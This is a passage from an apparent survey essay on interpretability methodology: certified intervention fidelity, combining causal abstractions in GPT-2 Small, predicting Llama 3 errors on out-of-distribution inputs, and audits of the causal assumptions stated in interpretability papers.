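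Ameisen and colleagues compare the single-prompt model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. They also studied the weights between features, since these are the same for every prompt. Interference between features often made the weights harder to interpret than the graphs, but the researchers could use them to explain how the model adds small numbers.

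Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. Anyone can now generate many graphs, but these support a general claim only if the researcher decides in advance which prompts count and reports failures as well as successes.

### A guarantee for the average test

If a researcher draws the tests at random, the results support a conclusion about all the tests that might have been drawn. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, turns this into a procedure. The researcher first declares the quantity of interest:

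θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from 𝒟 and I drawn from Π

The researcher draws an input X from the distribution 𝒟 and an intervention I from the distribution Π. Y is a score between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 whenever the network gives the algorithm's answer, θ is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) that an endless series of tests would produce.

If the number of tests, n, is fixed in advance, then by a standard result the observed average is within √(ln 40 ÷ 2n) of θ with 95% confidence. With 5,000 tests, that is 0.019 either way. But researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which invalidates this guarantee. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give a range after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all of the ranges contain θ. These ranges are wider. In the simplest version, the range after 5,000 tests is 0.046 either way.

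A second version works like a series of bets. For each possible value of θ, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the researcher can rule out a value if the gambler betting against it reaches 20. In Asiaee's experiments, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests. The procedure also lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures, if they weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling.

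Asiaee tested compressed versions of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each compressed network served as a high-level model of the original. In each test, every unit kept in the compressed network had probability p of being set to the value it takes on another image. Asiaee made the corresponding change in the original network and compared the two networks' answers. The table shows how often the answers matched when the compressed network kept 256 of 512 units.

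| How the compressed network was built | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activations vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units using learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With p at 0.1, 64 tests were enough to certify that the first version agrees with the original at least 90% of the time. With p at 0.5, Asiaee could not certify this for any of the twelve compressed networks, even though the networks and images were the same and only the interventions had changed. A claim of 99% fidelity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both Π and 𝒟.

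The certificate concerns an average, so it doesn't rule out rare errors like those of the handmade network. It can sometimes extend to a new distribution. For example, if the certified failure rate is at most 5% and no test is more than three times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the new failure rate is at most 15%. There is no such limit if the new inputs include something the old ones could never have contained, such as a currency that appears in no test prompt. The certificate also can't distinguish between two facts that always agree in 𝒟.

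Asiaee also points out that the method solves a problem of estimation but not the problem of identification, which is whether the high-level model captures the right causal structure. For example, the misleading carry variable in Llama reliably passed swaps on held-out sums, so a researcher could have validly certified a high score for it without learning anything about how Llama normally carries a one.

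### Explaining some inputs well or all inputs roughly

A researcher with an imperfect score can also narrow the claim. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what we should conclude when 70% of swaps succeed. The algorithm might be mostly right or completely misleading about the network.

GPT-2 Small was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it did perfectly. Distributed alignment search (DAS), applied at each layer, could swap each number separately up to the fourth layer, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, swapping the sum of the first two numbers worked for some pairs of inputs but not others. No causal model with a partial sum fitted perfectly at any layer.

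Their solution is to assign different inputs to different high-level models. One group of inputs might go to "add the first two numbers, then the third", and another to "add the last two, then the first". Any input that fits neither goes to a trivial model, which stores the total and outputs it. The trivial model had an IIA of 100% at every layer but says nothing about intermediate steps. They define the strength of the combined model as

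strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model ÷ all inputs)

To form the groups, they test every pair of inputs, using each input in the pair once as the base and once as the source. For each candidate model, they rank the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed and add them to a group until the group's IIA would fall below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its model, then repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

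The damaged copy of the handmade network shows the trade-off exactly. In every failed swap, the source is one of the four inputs that activate H3, and we can leave out all four or only some of them.

| Inputs assigned to the three-step algorithm | Strength | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 75% | 100% |
| 13 | 81% | 92% |
| 14 | 88% | 86% |
| 15 | 94% | 80% |
| 16 | 100% | 75% |

Every row describes the same network, and a researcher could publish any of them.

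Pîslar and colleagues found that combining causal models improves the trade-off. In a second task, GPT-2 Small evaluated 64 logical formulas, such as "not (X and not Y)" with X and Y given as true or false. At the tenth layer, two models each covered at most half of the inputs with an IIA of 100%, and their combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, though neither of its models reached 50%. With an IIA threshold of 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so the combinations had no advantage.

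The procedure chooses inputs by looking at how their swaps turned out, so a high IIA within a group is partly the result of that choice. This matters little when researchers can test all 64 or 1,000 inputs, because there are no untested inputs left to predict. For a language model, however, they would have to assign a new input to a group before testing it, and they can't do that from a list of past successes. The damaged copy has a simple rule, which is to leave out any input whose third object is 1 and whose fourth is 0, but Pîslar and colleagues' procedure doesn't provide a rule for the groups it produces.

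### Exceptions to a law or two different kinds

Keeping the three-step algorithm for the damaged copy would be a mistake, even though Fodor's tolerance of exceptions would allow it. The four failing inputs are only a quarter of the total, but they are half of the eight inputs in which the second pair differs. Like "jade", "second pair differs" combines two kinds here. More accurately, the copy detects a 0 followed by a 1.

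The intact network's errors on very unequal gaps look more like exceptions to a genuine law. When the gap in the second pair is 300, the network errs if the gap in the first pair is 1 but answers correctly if it is 10. So no realizer of "second pair differs" fails regardless of the first pair, and a single condition on the inputs covers all the errors. Here it makes sense to keep the variable and add the condition.

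We can therefore ask what the failures have in common. If they all come from one realizer of a high-level value, that value probably combines two kinds. If they occur across the realizers and we can state in advance when they will occur, we can keep the law and add a condition. We can't settle this from the share of inputs that fit, because that share depends on which inputs the researcher chose.

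GPT-2 Small's additions might fit neither case. At the seventh layer, which Pîslar and colleagues analyzed, the model may have added the first two numbers for some inputs and not yet for others. If the sum appears a layer later for the other inputs, the network uses one algorithm but reaches each step at different layers for different inputs. If the sum never appears for them, the network adds in more than one way. Average scores for each layer are compatible with both explanations, but following individual inputs from layer to layer would help decide between them.

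### Predicting answers on unfamiliar inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard separated implementation from explanation partly because a good explanation should help us predict new cases. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables located inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model help predict whether it will answer a question correctly after the wording or setting has changed.

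The study used five tasks. Two have well-understood steps, naming who receives something and comparing a price with two limits. Researchers know only part of how models do the other three, which are recalling facts (a test called RAVEL), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP). For each task, the researchers located the variables using ordinary inputs, then made two changes to the inputs that didn't affect how the right answer is determined, such as adding typos, replacing the dollar sign or using names from another language. The changes lowered the model's accuracy, from 98% to 71% in the worst case.

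Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses swaps to judge each new answer:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer and the activations that stand for the variable.
2. Copy those activations into runs on several familiar prompts that the model has answered correctly.
3. Use the high-level model to work out what each of those runs should now output, if the variable has the value implied by the answer to the new prompt.
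4. Take the share of runs that match as a score for how likely the new answer is to be correct.

The method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new prompt. The idea is that if the model still uses its usual mechanism, it will have stored a usable value in the usual place.

One rival predictor was the model's confidence, measured by the probability of the tokens in its answer. Another was a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They also trained the same kind of probe at the location of the causal variable. The scores below are AUC-ROC values, the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of the four versions they tried.

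| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last text token | Probe at causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Who receives it, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, added distractor | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
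| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings. The last-token probe scored higher on ordinary price questions, 0.96 to counterfactual simulation's 0.91, but fell to 0.63 with the new currency format. It had learned something that correlated with correct answers in the original prompts but not in the new ones.

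Another method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the variable's value and treats an uncertain reading as a warning. It needs no extra runs for the swaps, but it was usually less accurate. Confidence still scored higher in one case, 0.93 against 0.86, when the instruction-following prompts became longer.

These results are better evidence for generality than another high IIA on familiar inputs would be, because Huang and colleagues located the variables before changing the prompts. But the results don't show that the mechanism works on every new input. The method succeeds by finding the inputs on which the mechanism seems to have failed. In effect, it makes "the model uses this algorithm" a conditional claim and gives users a way to check each new case.

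Predicting the model's errors is also weaker evidence about its ordinary mechanism than it may appear. Suppose the located direction recorded the correct value but the model didn't normally use it, and swaps along it worked through an unrelated pathway. The recorded value would still differ from the model's answer whenever the model made a mistake, so it would still predict errors.

Huang and colleagues found that locations with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, until the IIA came close to 100%. Some locations in early layers had a strong effect on the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because, they think, the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest that when two locations have a similar IIA, researchers might prefer the one that predicts better. This is sensible because it uses information that swaps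 on familiar inputs can't provide.

### Stating what a claim assumes

A network's weights don't change when its inputs do, so its low-level equations hold on every input. The high-level functions may not, because a new input can produce states for which the state map no longer works. In causal inference, the theory of transportability describes when findings from one population apply to another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted this theory, and that they could predict many failures to generalize if they did.

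Judea Pearl's ladder of causation sorts claims into association, intervention and counterfactuals. Suppose a researcher makes a model refuse harmful requests by altering its activations. This intervention shows that the change produces refusals under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks. Likewise, a counterfactual result showing that the change would have caused a refusal on one prompt doesn't support a claim about other prompts.

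A network has no hidden randomness, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed shows what would have happened in that run. Joshi and colleagues place counterfactuals about a single run at the top of the ladder and consider them largely unverifiable without further assumptions, which is too pessimistic for activations. Their concern does apply to high-level variables when the intervention is ambiguous. For networks, generalizing from one run to another is usually harder than moving from an intervention to a counterfactual.

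They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. In roughly half, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method had shown, for instance when a paper uses "encodes" to describe the result of an activation swap. They attributed this to unsettled vocabulary and did not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a more specific complaint. Economists who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions that allow them to infer it from their data, and interpretability researchers normally don't. Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including the ones that introduced DAS and applied it to Alpaca:

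- None had a section on its identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four didn't state them.
- None directly tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it, though three examined how sensitive their results were.
- Five offered a score, such as how completely a circuit reproduces a behavior, as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required. Three did so in part, including both DAS papers.

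The remaining two papers, one of them Makelov and colleagues' paper on misleading directions, separated scores from assumptions. Both were written to criticize existing methods.

The audit covers only ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and one person coded. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no sections on assumptions, but its two coders read only abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section would almost never appear. They also often disagreed about what counted as a partial discussion. The ten-paper audit shows that prominent papers omit these statements, but neither audit measures how common the omission is.

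Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each, and explain what would follow if they failed. For causal abstraction, they name two assumptions: the match between network and algorithm holds under intervention, and the search has found a real match instead of an accident of training. They answer the objection that such statements would become boilerplate by asking reviewers to distinguish serious statements from perfunctory ones.

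A general claim also needs to specify the range of inputs, which neither of the two assumptions mentions. For the handmade network, one could simply state that the objects are whole numbers from 0 to 199, that each swap replaces both units that represent a pair, and that every swapped value comes from an actual input.
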